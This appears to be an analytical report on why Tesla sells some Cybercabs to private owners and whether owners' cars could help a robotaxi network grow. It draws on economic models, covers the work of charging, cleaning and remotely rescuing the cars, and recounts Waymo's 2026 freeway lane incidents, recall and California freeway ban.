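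Selling moves much of this risk to the buyer, along with the loss in the car's value. Tesla keeps the risk that upkeep costs more than it planned, but it can respond by raising the fee. In exchange for passing on the other risks, Tesla gives up its share of any boom. *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey thinks the robotaxi market could be worth up to $430 billion in 2035. A company that believed this forecast would want to keep as many cars as it could fill.

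### Why sell a car that would earn more as a taxi?

Tesla plans to keep the great majority of its Cybercabs and sell a few for $29,990 plus a monthly fee. If it expects each car to bring in $136,000 as a taxi, selling any looks foolish and might mean that Tesla doesn't believe its own forecasts. That suspicion would be fair if Tesla were selling most of the cars while promising large profits from taxis, but there are better explanations for selling a few.

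Tesla's choice to sell or keep a car should depend on how much that additional car would earn, not on the average robotaxi's earnings. If Austin has only enough passengers to keep 1,000 robotaxis busy, another 100 will mostly take trips from the first 1,000 or wait at the kerb. Tesla could therefore sensibly believe that its average robotaxi is very profitable and still prefer to sell the next one. The table of break-even points suggests that a car that would drive only 30 paid miles a day is worth far more to Tesla sold than kept.

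Tesla does not always have to choose between selling cars and keeping them. When its factory can build only a few cars, each one it sells leaves one fewer for its taxi service. Once the factory can build more cars than the service can use, Tesla can fill its fleet and sell the rest, and any price above the cost of building them adds to its profit.

A private sale can still cost Tesla some fares. Under the example's assumptions, Tesla makes about $2,560 a year from a private owner, including the profit on the sale. It would make the same from a passenger who rode about 1,700 miles a year in its taxis, provided it had spare cars. Selling a Cybercab to one of its most regular passengers could therefore leave Tesla worse off. The best buyer is someone who drives 12,000 miles a year in a Toyota and would never have taken taxis for all those miles.

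This also helps explain why Tesla does not let buyers charge fares. If it did, a buyer could pay $29,990 for a car that might contribute $27,000 a year as a taxi, and Tesla would give up that income. The ban makes the car less attractive to buyers, but it lets Tesla offer a low price to people who only want to ride in the car while keeping the taxi income for itself. If Tesla later lets businesses run fleets of Cybercabs, it will probably want a higher price or a share of their fares.

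Money per car has little to do with the handful of Cybercabs that Tesla means to deliver in December. A hundred sales would bring in $3 million, which is trivial for Tesla, so those sales are better explained as a trial. Money per car will matter when Tesla can build Cybercabs faster than it can find passengers for them. If Tesla then sells them in large numbers, that will probably mean that it gains more by selling an additional car than by keeping it, however much the average car in its fleet earns.

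## Whether owners' cars would help a robotaxi network grow

A taxi company that wants more cars normally has to buy them. If private owners paid for the cars and lent them out, the company could add cars as fast as people would buy them. Jain argued in January that Tesla could expand its network this way without spending heavily on a fleet, and take a cut of the fares. *如果Cybercab真能赚钱，特斯拉为什么要卖给你* (2026), a November commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that buyers would supply parking as well as money, while Tesla kept control of dispatch.

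Owners' cars could help a robotaxi network grow only if owners lend them to it. Tesla's terms bar Cybercab buyers from carrying paying passengers without the company's authorisation, so the cars it delivers in December will add nothing to the network. Musk says he still wants a lending scheme, which might help the network grow.

### What analysts have said

Most analysts who comment on Tesla's robotaxis judge how fast the fleet is growing and what the shares are worth. Barclays wrote in July 2026 that Tesla's perceived advantage was its ability to grow quickly, but that many investors now saw its growth as somewhat slow, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. Tesla's shares had fallen nearly 17 per cent that year but still cost more than 166 times the company's expected annual earnings. Paul Miller of the research firm Forrester pointed out that Tesla had still driven far fewer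 miles without a monitor than Waymo, which had driven more than 220 million through March.

Colin Langan of Wells Fargo came closer to the question of who should supply the cars when he asked on the July earnings call why Tesla still had dozens of robotaxis, not hundreds, and what was stopping it from adding more. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, replied that even a few cars can cover a lot of miles. Vaibhav Taneja, the finance chief, said there were problems with operations as well as software, and that Tesla wanted to solve them in a small fleet first. In Reuters' account, neither blamed a shortage of money.

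The Huxiu commentary reports that mobility services make up nearly a third of Morgan Stanley's target price for Tesla shares. The bank evidently expects a large business, but a network of Tesla's own cars could justify the same figure, so it isn't evidence that owners' cars would help the network grow.

Analysts seem to have published very little about the sale to owners since Tesla announced it on 13 November. The Huxiu commentary, the fullest argument to appear since then, concludes that selling cars is a way around the limits that regulation and daily operations put on the taxi fleet. It notes that Tesla can build more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year but had registered only 573 in Texas by mid-November. Selling does bring in cash for cars that the fleet can't use yet, but if an owner later lends a car to the network, it will need the same permits and have to operate in the same service area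 as Tesla's own cars.

### Whether money is what limits the fleet

Tesla's recent growth weakens the claim that it needs owners' money, because it expanded its fleet without using any owners' cars. Texas's register of driverless vehicles listed 42 Teslas when it was first published, about five months before the Huxiu commentary appeared, and 1,302 by mid-November.

The cost of building the cars is also small for a company of Tesla's size. If a Cybercab costs $25,000 to build, 100,000 of them would cost $2.5 billion, and Tesla expected to spend more than $20 billion on factories, computing and robotaxis in 2026 alone. A million cars would cost $25 billion, and buyers' money would then matter a great deal, but Tesla is a long way from having enough passengers for that many.

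Outside money would be worth more to Waymo than to Tesla, because Waymo pays more for each car and borrows at a high rate. At $52,000 to $100,000 each, the 16,000 cars Waymo wants to add by the end of 2027 would cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion. But even the higher figure is far less than the annual loss of the Alphabet division that includes Waymo, and lending schemes would not pay for Waymo's engineers.

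A better version of the argument is that a company takes on more risk when it owns its fleet. *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (Maryland Smith, 2026) summarises Noh, Tunca and Xu's comparison of Uber's business model with Waymo's. Uber can bring more drivers onto the road by taking a smaller commission, and when it cuts fares to compete, it loses revenue but has no cars of its own standing idle. A company that has bought its fleet risks large losses in the same price war. Tunca cites Cruise, the robotaxi business that General Motors gave up after spending heavily on research and capacity.

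The flexible supply in that study comes from human drivers, but a company that relied on owners' driverless cars would shift some of the same risk to the owners. It would shift only the risk of buying cars, not the cost of research, which GM would still have had to pay for at Cruise. In return, owners would want either a larger share of the fares or the freedom to stop lending their cars when fares fell.

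### A city with a two-hour peak

Owners' cars are most useful to a company when it needs extra cars for only a short time. Suppose people in a city want 1,500 robotaxi rides an hour for 12 ordinary hours of the day, and 3,000 an hour during a two-hour evening peak. If each car completes 1.5 rides an hour, counting the time spent driving to each passenger, the company needs 1,000 cars in ordinary hours and 2,000 at the peak. A car that works all 14 hours makes 21 rides, about as many as a Waymo makes in a day.

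At a fare of $2.00 a mile, a 3.9-mile trip brings in $7.80 and leaves about $5.80 after running costs. Each company car also costs about $55 a day, even when idle. This includes $15,000 a year in fixed costs, plus the $25,000 cost of building the car spread over five years.

A car that works all day earns about $122, which more than covers that $55 daily cost. A car that the company buys only for peak demand makes three rides a day and earns about $17, so it loses $38 a day.

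An owner's car avoids the $55, because the owner has already paid for it. But it probably starts in a suburb. If it takes 20 minutes to reach the passengers and 20 minutes to get home, it has time for only two rides during the peak, so the company needs 1,500 owners' cars to do the work of 1,000 of its own. The extra 13 miles or so of empty driving cost about $4. If Tesla keeps 30 per cent of the fares, as Musk once suggested, the three possible fleets compare as follows:

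| Fleet | Rides a day | Company's daily profit | Daily profit if peak fares double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 company cars | 21,000 | $66,800 | $90,200 |
| 2,000 company cars | 24,000 | $29,200 | $76,000 |
| 1,000 company cars and 1,500 owners' cars at the peak | 24,000 | $73,800 | $104,200 |

Profit here means what is left after the costs of the cars, before research and other general costs. The last column assumes riders accept the higher fare.

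The mixed fleet does better in both cases. At ordinary fares, a company that buys enough cars to meet peak demand loses more than half its profit, and it would do better to leave 3,000 people a day without a ride. Peak fares would have to rise to about $20 a ride, 2.6 times the ordinary fare, to cover the cost of a car used only at the peak.

Owners would be hard to persuade to take part. An owner who let strangers ride in the car for two hours would make about $3 at ordinary fares and about $14 at double fares. Neither figure deducts the cost of commercial insurance, which Tesla has not yet offered to owners. Insurance for a full-time robotaxi costs perhaps $8,000 a year, or $22 a day, so an owner would need a much cheaper policy that covered only the hours when the car was lent out.

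Owners may also need their cars to get home during the evening peak. If one owner in five can spare the car for the whole peak, and a quarter of those are willing to lend it on any given day, the company can count on 5 per cent of owners. It would need 30,000 owners in the city to get its 1,500 cars.

Rush hour is therefore the worst peak for owners to cover. A concert or a Saturday night suits them much better, because most family cars are parked at home then. If three cars in five were free, the same city would need only 10,000 owners. Using company-owned cars also looks worse for a weekly event, because a car that made three rides a week would need a fare of about $130 to pay for itself, while an owner's car would cover its running costs at a fare of less than $6.

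### When lending saves the company money

Wang, Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Sharing economy in the era of full automation*, modelled this kind of mixed fleet over a whole day. In their model, a company has a fixed number of its own driverless cars and can rent more from private owners. It sets a payment for each hour and each part of the city, and owners lend their cars if the payment exceeds the least they would accept. The company then decides where to send every car. It tries to minimise the sum of payments to owners, driving costs and the fares it loses when it cannot serve a rider.

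Lending cuts the company's costs when owners can spare their cars at the times riders want to travel, when they do not demand the cars back long before they need them, and when the cars do not have to travel far between rides. These conditions are hard to meet because each car must finish its ride and then return to its owner. Suppose a rider wants to go downtown at half past eight and the trip takes half an hour each way. If the company rents cars by the clock hour, it must pay for both the eight o'clock and nine o'clock hours to provide one half-hour ride, unless the car carries other passengers in the remaining time.

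The payments also rise faster than the number of cars. Wang and colleagues assume that the lowest payments owners will accept are spread evenly over a range. If 1,000 owners are available and their minimums run from $5 to $25 an hour, an offer of $10 attracts 250 cars and costs $2,500 an hour. An offer of $15 attracts twice as many cars but costs three times as much, $7,500 an hour, because the company has to pay the higher rate to all 500 owners.

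The researchers also applied the model to Chicago, using public data. Empty cars tended to gather in the busy areas, but some outlying districts still got good service because fewer riders there were competing for a car. Suburban owners' cars might therefore find passengers nearby without going downtown.

### What happens when anyone can buy a car to lend

A lending scheme would also change who buys cars. Some people might buy one because the fares would help pay for it, while others might give theirs up because the taxis were so convenient. *To Own or Not to Own?* (Li and Zardini, 2026) models both effects and is the closest formal test of the claim that owners would supply a growing network.

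Everyone in the model needs a car for some share of the day. They can own one and lend it out, own one and keep it to themselves, or not own one. Those without a car request one through an app, which sends the nearest idle car within two kilometres. Riders pay $18.75 for each hour on board, the platform keeps a quarter of that, and running the car costs its owner $6 an hour. That leaves the owner about $8 for each hour with a passenger, before the cost of driving to pickups.

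An owner who wants the car back may find it in the middle of a trip. Li and Zardini count this as a failure unless the trip will end within five minutes, and they assume that it bothers people more the more they use their car. The owner's gain from lending is then:

Gain = time lent × share of that time with a passenger × (net income per unit of passenger time − access penalty × owner's own use)

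The terms in brackets don't depend on how long the owner lends the car. If the result is positive, the owner therefore lends the car whenever it is free, and if it is negative, the owner never lends it. The owners who never lend are those who drive a lot.

The most important result for a robotaxi network is that a lending market can exist in fewer cities when everyone travels during the same few hours. The researchers kept the average person's travel at 58.6 minutes a day but squeezed everybody's trips into shorter parts of the day. When travel was spread over 24 or 12 hours, a lending market could exist in a wide range of cities. With eight hours, it could exist only in fairly dense cities where driverless cars were cheap, and with four hours it could not exist at all.

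The paper's baseline figures help explain why. If a driverless car costs no more than an ordinary one, people in the model buy one for themselves only if they would use it for more than about 51 minutes a day. When travel is spread over 12 hours, owners lend their cars if they use them for less than 74 to 110 minutes, depending on how far the car has to drive to each pickup. Plenty of people would therefore use a car enough to buy one but little enough to lend it. When all travel happens within four hours, the limit for lending drops to between 25 and 37 minutes, so everyone who would buy a car for personal use would use it too much to lend it. Someone could still buy a car only to earn fares, but it would need a passenger on board for 98 per cent of the four hours to cover its cost.

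Actual conditions are more favorable than the four-hour case, since people also take taxis at lunchtime and late at night. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that an owner's need for the car is unrelated to how busy the service is. The paper acknowledges that this overstates how reliably owners get their cars back if they travel at the same times as riders.

Li and Zardini also show how a glut of cars would hurt owners. They first modelled a medium-density city where existing owners could lend their cars but nobody could buy or sell one. This is roughly what would happen if Tesla made its customers' cars driverless overnight. About 37 per cent of people lent a car, and those cars had a passenger for only 6.1 per cent of the time they were available. An owner who lent a car for 11 hours a day would make about $5 after running costs, but owning the car cost almost $32 a day.

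When people could also buy cars or give them up, the share who lent their cars fell to 17.1 per cent. Those cars were busy 23.5 per cent of the time, which would bring in about $20 a day. The service carried 80 per cent more passenger time than before, and some former owners had become riders. The glut might therefore be temporary, but it would end because people gave up owning cars, whereas the scheme is supposed to help Tesla sell them.

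The best evidence for the capital argument comes from the model's densest city, in the case where driverless cars cost $30 a day more than ordinary ones. Existing owners alone could not sustain a service there. When anyone could buy a car, people who hardly travelled bought cars purely to earn fares, and they supplied the whole fleet. Their cars carried passengers 73.4 per cent of the time. Private money did create a taxi service, but it came from small investors in taxis rather than families lending out a car they would otherwise leave parked. Tesla's September web form, which invited people to buy fleets of Cybercabs, was aimed at such investors.

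A network that depends on such investors is fragile. When the researchers cut the time each car could work by about an hour and a half a day, the service in that city collapsed, because the investors could no longer cover their costs and nobody else was willing to lend a car. The platform's commission can have a similar effect. In one medium-density case with the standard fare, the platform earned the most with a commission of about 32 per cent. When it kept more, cars became scarce and 11 per cent of the travel by people without cars went unserved. At still higher commissions, the researchers found no working market.

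A lending network also has trouble getting started. Every version of the model has a stable outcome in which nobody lends because there are no riders, and nobody tries to ride because there are no cars. Li and Zardini do not include cars owned by the platform, but a company fleet is an obvious way to avoid this, because it gives riders a reason to open the app before the first owner joins. This is another point in favour of Tesla starting with its own cars.

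### Human drivers as the alternative for busy hours

Owners' driverless cars would have to compete with the people who already drive for Uber and Lyft. In *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits*, a report for the Eno Center for Transportation, Truslow and Higgins (2026) argue that human drivers will remain important because they can respond to changes in demand. The centre's summary considers a network in which robotaxis handle only the steady demand and human drivers cover the peaks. Lyft helped fund the research and has an interest in the conclusion, though the centre kept editorial control.

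The argument is sound but incomplete. Human drivers are available now, and they can choose to work at rush hour, when many car owners are driving home in their own cars. They can also drive outside a robotaxi's service area. But they want to be paid for their time, and a driver who gets rides for only two hours a day may find other work.

Freund, Lobel and Zhao, in *On the Supply of Autonomous Vehicles in Platforms*, found that this creates a problem for the robotaxis. They compared four arrangements:

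- an open platform to which a robotaxi supplier and human drivers both bring their own cars
- a service that the robotaxi supplier runs without human drivers
- a platform that leases driverless cars
- a single company that controls the whole chain

Every arrangement with human drivers risks underusing driverless cars, because the platform has to give the drivers enough rides to keep them from leaving. The open platform can do far worse than a single company unless the parties agree in advance how much the platform will use the driverless cars.

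The outside suppliers in that paper are human drivers, so the result applies to some car owners better than others. A family that bought a Tesla for its own use can go a month without a fare because it still uses the car. A business that bought fifty Cybercabs needs steady work to pay for them. Tesla would have to promise that business some rides, and in quiet hours those rides would otherwise have gone to Tesla's own cars.

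Whoever supplies the extra cars, they are more useful if one system dispatches the whole fleet. Lian and van Ryzin (2025), in *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride-Hailing*, modelled a fixed fleet of driverless cars alongside a flexible pool of human drivers. They calculate the number of cars a service needs like this:

Cars needed = idle cars + rides per hour × (pickup time + trip time)

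Pickup time falls as the number of idle cars rises, because the nearest one is likely to be closer. In one of Lian and van Ryzin's numerical settings, doubling the idle cars cuts pickup time by about 24 per cent. Suppose 600 people an hour want 20-minute rides, and 100 idle cars would give a pickup time of six minutes. One platform could serve them all with about 326 cars, while two platforms with 300 riders an hour each would need about 354 in total. Owners who lent their cars through a rival app would therefore help riders less than owners who joined Tesla's network. Lian and van Ryzin also found that driverless cars always lower fares when they share a dispatch platform with human drivers.

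### Why cheap cars weaken the case for owners

Lower fares help riders but can make a lending scheme unprofitable for the company that runs it. In *Ride-Hailing Platforms*, Siddiq and Taylor (2021) studied how access to driverless cars would affect two ride-hailing companies that compete for both riders and human drivers. Access lowers the companies' profits if they own the cars and the cars are expensive, or if private individuals own the cars and the cars are cheap.

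UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits* explains that ride-hailing companies can end up worse off when privately owned driverless cars are cheap to call into service, because a rival can call on them too. With plenty of cars available, both companies cut fares until the price war costs them more than they save on drivers' pay. When the cars are expensive, neither company can add so many so easily. In the model, society as a whole gains from privately owned driverless cars whatever they cost. If the cars are cheap, riders' gains exceed the combined losses of drivers and the companies. If they are expensive, riders and drivers together end up worse off, but the companies' extra profits more than make up for it.

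A $29,990 Cybercab is cheap for a driverless car, so on this reasoning Tesla should own its taxis and leave schemes for using private owners' cars to companies with costlier vehicles. Waymo, whose cars cost far more, has no such scheme. But the price war Siddiq and Taylor describe depends on both companies being able to use owners' cars, and Tesla's contract forbids Cybercab owners from working for another platform without its permission. If Tesla opens its network to owners and keeps that rule, Uber will not be able to use their Cybercabs, and Tesla can decide for itself how many to admit.

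## Who charges, cleans and rescues the car

Besides driving, a taxi driver fills the tank, wipes the seats, notices a soft tyre and moves the car when a police officer asks. Somebody else has to do these jobs for a driverless car, and also keep its sensors clean and aligned. Waymo and Tesla pay people to do this work for their fleets. The buyer of a private Cybercab will do some of it at home, but Tesla has not yet explained who will do parts of the rest.

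### Waymo's depots

Waymo's cars return to depots, where workers charge, clean and repair them and check their sensors. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 98 Jaguars and 102 Ojais at one San Francisco depot on the afternoon of 7 October. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, so this depot may have held about a sixth of them, though some of the cars there could have been waiting to enter service.

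A depot works best when its cars are close together. Bloomberg estimates that Waymo has more than 900 cars in about 120 square miles of Los Angeles, or over seven per square mile (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). Orlando has fewer than one per square mile, so a depot of the same size there would have far fewer cars nearby. Driving to the depot also costs money and presumably accounts for some of Waymo's empty miles.

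Contractors do much of the hands-on work, including in San Francisco. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed one of them, who described finding human faeces, and worse, in the back seats. The worker is anonymous and the outlet, Bay Area Current, is openly hostile to Waymo. But Musk, who has an interest in making robotaxis sound pleasant, also complained of bodily fluids on the seats of Tesla's cars. According to Pappas, he told shareholders that Tesla would have to make the seats easy to clean.

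### Advice from a distance

Remote staff deal with problems on the road, such as a car that has stopped because it cannot determine whether a lane is closed. Nobody watches a Waymo car continuously, so it has to request help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car sends a specific question, a person answers, and the software accepts or rejects the advice.

Waymo's remote staff do not drive the car, but some of those in the United States can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February that it had never done this outside training, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

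At that time Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any moment for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Filling 70 posts day and night takes nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo probably employs about one remote worker for every ten cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half the remote staff work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines. A team based only in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing.

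Distance delays the signal between a Waymo car and its remote centres, typically by 150 milliseconds each way for American centres and 250 for those abroad. Somebody steering a car from the Philippines would see the road a quarter of a second late, and their commands would take another quarter of a second to reach the car. A car going 30 mph travels 22 feet in that half-second. The delay would be alarming for a remote driver, but it matters much less to someone answering a question about a closed lane.

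Bad advice from remote workers is a bigger risk. Waymo stresses that its cars can reject such advice, but they do not always do so. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a case in which a remote worker gave a Waymo wrong information and the car then passed a school bus that had its stop sign out.

It is hard to judge how much the cars depend on this help, because all seven companies that Markey's office asked refused to say how often their staff step in. Waymo said it had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile but gave no figures, according to TechDaily's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse to Reveal Remote Assistance Usage*.

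It is also hard to tell from an average of one agent for every 43 cars how Waymo would cope if many cars needed help at once. San Francisco's mayor asked members of Congress for regulation after Waymos caused gridlock on 4 July, as Reist notes.

Public emergency services do some of the rescue work, because worried people call 911 when passengers fall asleep. In Los Angeles, firefighters opened a robotaxi's door to ask a man if he was OK, according to The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026).

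### How Tesla moves a stuck car

Tesla's remote staff can drive the car. Tesla told Markey in March that they may take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this avoids waiting for a first responder or field worker to fetch the car, eWeek's *Not So Autonomous* reports. According to TechSpot, staff drive the car only after other help has failed, and those who do so are all Tesla employees in Austin or Palo Alto. Musk compared it to driving a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网科技.

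Remote driving should free some cars that advice alone would not. If a car has driven up a blocked alley and its software can't find a way out, a Tesla employee can reverse it remotely. But safety then depends on the connection and on that employee's skill. Tesla did not tell Markey's office how long the connection's delay is. At 10 mph, a car would travel about 7 feet during a half-second delay, which is far enough to hit a bollard.

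Tesla has been less open about who cleans and charges its robotaxis. In its September web form, Tesla invited outsiders to build "mobility hubs", so it may want other companies to take on some of this work.

### The hidden joystick

The Cybercab also has a virtual joystick on its touchscreen for somebody inside to move the car. On 7 September, four days after the public could first book rides, passenger Matthew Skrzypczak posted a video of it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab has a hidden virtual joystick to drive it manually*, describes buttons beside the joystick for opening the doors and calling support, and a camera view on the other half of the screen. Skrzypczak tried to drive, but the car did not respond.

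Sina's *手动也能开走？！* (2026) reports that at least one other passenger saw a similar screen. It also describes an earlier sighting, on 30 August, at a Tesla charging station in Austin, where a Cybercab had parked itself slightly out of position and the charging cable could not reach it. An employee in the car brought up the manual controls, drove out of the bay and reversed back in.

Lambert and the Sina article both say the joystick is probably a tool for staff to move a car in a depot or out of a tight spot, and the charging station incident fits this well. Potter writes that the joystick raised questions about how hands-off the rides are, but it is weak evidence that they are not hands-off. Tesla has not explained why passengers could see it.

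More troubling, the side cameras in the video seemed to be frozen on an image from a charging station the car had already left. If the joystick had worked, Skrzypczak would have been steering without a live view of the car's sides.

### The rescue software for owners

Buyers will also need a way to free a stuck car. According to Levin, Musk told shareholders on 3 December that Tesla's software for this was still a week or two away.

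Musk also said Tesla could not simply give owners the remote-driving tool its own staff use, because opening it to everyone on the internet would be dangerous. That is a fair worry, since a thief with a stolen password could drive off in someone's car.

A joystick that worked only for a person in the seat would avoid the delay and most of this danger. But that person might be a child or an adult who has never learned to drive, and people who cannot drive are among those with the most to gain from a Cybercab. The joystick would also be useless when the car is empty. Tesla has not described what it is building, which could be as simple as a button that makes the car try another way out.

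If the software is late, Tesla's staff could rescue the first customers' cars as they rescue its robotaxis. That would be easy with the "few" cars Musk plans to sell in December, but a much larger commitment with 100,000.

### A private Cybercab's week

The subscription covers routine upkeep, but the owner charges and cleans the car. The table applies this division to an imaginary bad week for an owner in Austin.

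| Day | What happens | Who deals with it | What Tesla has not publicly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The battery is low | The owner plugs the car in and pays for the electricity | How an owner straightens a car that has parked too far from the cable |
| Tuesday | Mud covers a camera | Probably the owner, as part of cleaning | Who checks that the camera works properly afterwards |
| Wednesday | A tyre wears out | Tesla, under the subscription | Whether the car may drive itself to the workshop while the owner is at work |
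| Thursday | The car stops behind a badly parked lorry | Tesla's remote staff, if the reported remote support covers this | What the owner can do from the seat, and how long help should take |
| Friday | A shopping trolley dents a door | The owner or an insurer | Who decides whether the car is fit to drive itself again |
| Saturday | A child is sick on the seat | The owner | Nothing important |
| Sunday | The car loses its connection in an underground garage | Roadside assistance, perhaps | How a crew moves a car with no steering wheel if its software will not respond |

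Monday's problem is the same one that Tesla's employee had to solve with the joystick in August. The owner of an ordinary car would just move it forward a couple of feet, but a Cybercab owner may have to send the car round the block and hope that it parks better next time.

Owners without a charger at home have a harder time. They could ride to a public charger and plug the car in, but that would use up some of the time the car was supposed to save. Even if the car could go alone at night, someone there would still have to plug it in.

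The chores would also be difficult for some of the people who would benefit most from the car. A blind owner could travel alone in a Cybercab but might not notice mud on its camera, and someone with weak hands might struggle with the charging cable. They would need help from a relative or a paid service, whereas a robotaxi passenger can leave the chores to the company.

### Whether scattered cars cost more to support

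A fleet's cars sleep together in depots, and private cars sleep at thousands of addresses. This makes little difference to the cost of remote advice, because an agent in Austin can help a car in Tampa as easily as one across the street. Adding private cars should even make each request cheaper to handle. Call centres plan their staffing with a rule of roughly this kind:

Agents needed = average requests in progress + 2 × square root of that number

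The second term provides spare agents for busy moments. With four requests in progress on average, a company needs eight agents, or two per request. With 100 in progress, it needs 120, or 1.2 per request. Tesla would need fewer agents per request if the same staff supported both its robotaxis and its customers' cars.

A private car should also need less help because it drives less. Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week in February, or about 57,000 for each remote worker on duty. A private car that drives 12,000 miles a year covers about 230 a week. If it needed help as often per mile as a Waymo, one worker on duty could support about 250 private cars instead of 43. This estimate is rough because Tesla's staff may spend longer on each case when they drive the car themselves. Private cars could also need help more often, since every driveway and apartment garage is different,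 though a car ought to get better at handling a driveway it uses every day.

Servicing scattered cars costs more when a technician has to travel to each one. If a sensor check takes 10 minutes, a technician in a depot needs about 33 hours to check 200 cars. Checking the same cars at their owners' homes, with 20 minutes of travel for each, would take 100 hours. Tesla could avoid most of the extra time by having the cars drive themselves to a workshop overnight, which ordinary carmakers can't do. Someone would still have to go to any car that cannot move.

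The distance a recovery crew travels grows roughly with the square root of the area it covers, so a crew with four times the area has to go about twice as far. Tesla restricts private Cybercabs to places where it already runs robotaxis, which helps keep recovery costs down because the same crews can serve both. Support would get much more expensive if Tesla sold cars in small towns with no robotaxi fleet nearby.

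Private owners may also expect faster help. When a robotaxi breaks down, the company can send the passenger another one and collect the broken car later. An owner whose only car breaks down on the way to work has no replacement unless Tesla provides a taxi ride.

Owners help offset these costs by doing a lot of work unpaid. They park the car on their own property, plug it in when they get home and clean it at the weekend. A fleet company has to rent the space and pay somebody for each of those jobs. A family car should also need less cleaning than a taxi, because the people who dirty it usually have to keep using it. Where Tesla runs plenty of its own robotaxis, a privately owned Cybercab probably costs the company less to look after than one of those robotaxis, at least once owners can free a stuck car themselves.

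This saving would shrink if owners started letting their cars carry paying passengers. If a passenger spills a drink while the owner is at work, someone else has to clean the car before the next trip, so the network would need depots and paid cleaners for owners' cars as well.

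## The freeway halt and the power to stop every car

Remote staff and recovery crews help one car at a time. In 2026 Waymo also had a fleet-wide software fault that sometimes took cars into closed freeway lanes. The company pulled its driverless cars off freeways nationwide in May and again in November. Before the second halt, California had already ordered it to take them off freeways in the state.

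### The first pause and the recall

The first incidents were in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway works once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo gave this account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that oversees vehicle recalls, and it appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo's internal Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how it identified and responded to closures.

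On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes closed for active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had failed to recognise the works, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the second case, a car might, for example, drive between two cones to avoid a lorry drifting towards it.

One passenger wrote on X that the car had "blasted through cones", swerved around huge trucks and sped away from the police. The passenger also wrote of having "felt utterly helpless" (post reproduced in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

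The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. Waymo's public statement cited "recent technical learnings" but did not mention a particular incident, according to SFist (2026). The number of cars involved became public in June, when Waymo filed a recall.

In a recall of this kind, the manufacturer reports a safety defect to NHTSA and has to fix it free of charge, which for software usually means an update over the internet. Waymo's recall covered all 3,871 of its cars that could use freeways without a driver. It was the company's second recall in under two months, after one for cars that could drive into flooded roads, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*.

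Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The update was meant to help cars better recognise freeway roadworks, give them priority over other hazards and slow down whenever they might be inside a work zone. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

### The return to freeways and the November incidents

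Waymo told NHTSA that it began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, but it did not announce the return of freeway rides until 29 July, as Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. It may have driven on freeways without public passengers during the month in between. Freeway rides returned first in Phoenix, and a spokesperson expected the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days.

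The update did not solve the problem. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The 13 entries in April and May bring the year's total to at least 24.

Two November incidents led to California's order. In one, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In the other, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280, using patrol cars to hold back all the traffic behind them, when a Waymo went briefly onto the shoulder to try to pass them. In a widely shared video, an officer swerves in front of it to make it slow down.

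The dates are uncertain. Potter puts the Burlingame incident on 5 November and the traffic break a day later. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on Tuesday 17 November, places both in the previous week, which began on 9 November. The recall documents list three entries for the 9th. If those were the three cars near Burlingame, the traffic break was probably on the 10th and the state acted the next day. This sequence seems likelier than Potter's.

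### What California ordered

The California DMV imposed the freeway ban on 11 November by changing two of Waymo's permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesperson, told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working. He said they had done so despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

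The order does not apply to city streets, and it still allows freeway testing with a trained specialist behind the wheel. Waymo will need that testing to show that a new version works.

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are meant to handle, according to the local news site MyNewsLA (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The DMV will then decide whether the cars can return. It has not published a deadline or a specific standard, such as a number of miles without an incident. Another software update alone is unlikely to be enough, since Waymo had already installed one in June.

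The DMV had adopted new rules for driverless cars on 28 April, which it said strengthened its oversight and enforcement (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The freeway order was a fairly narrow use of the DMV's authority, since it barred Waymo only from the roads where the fault had appeared and let it keep the rest of its business.

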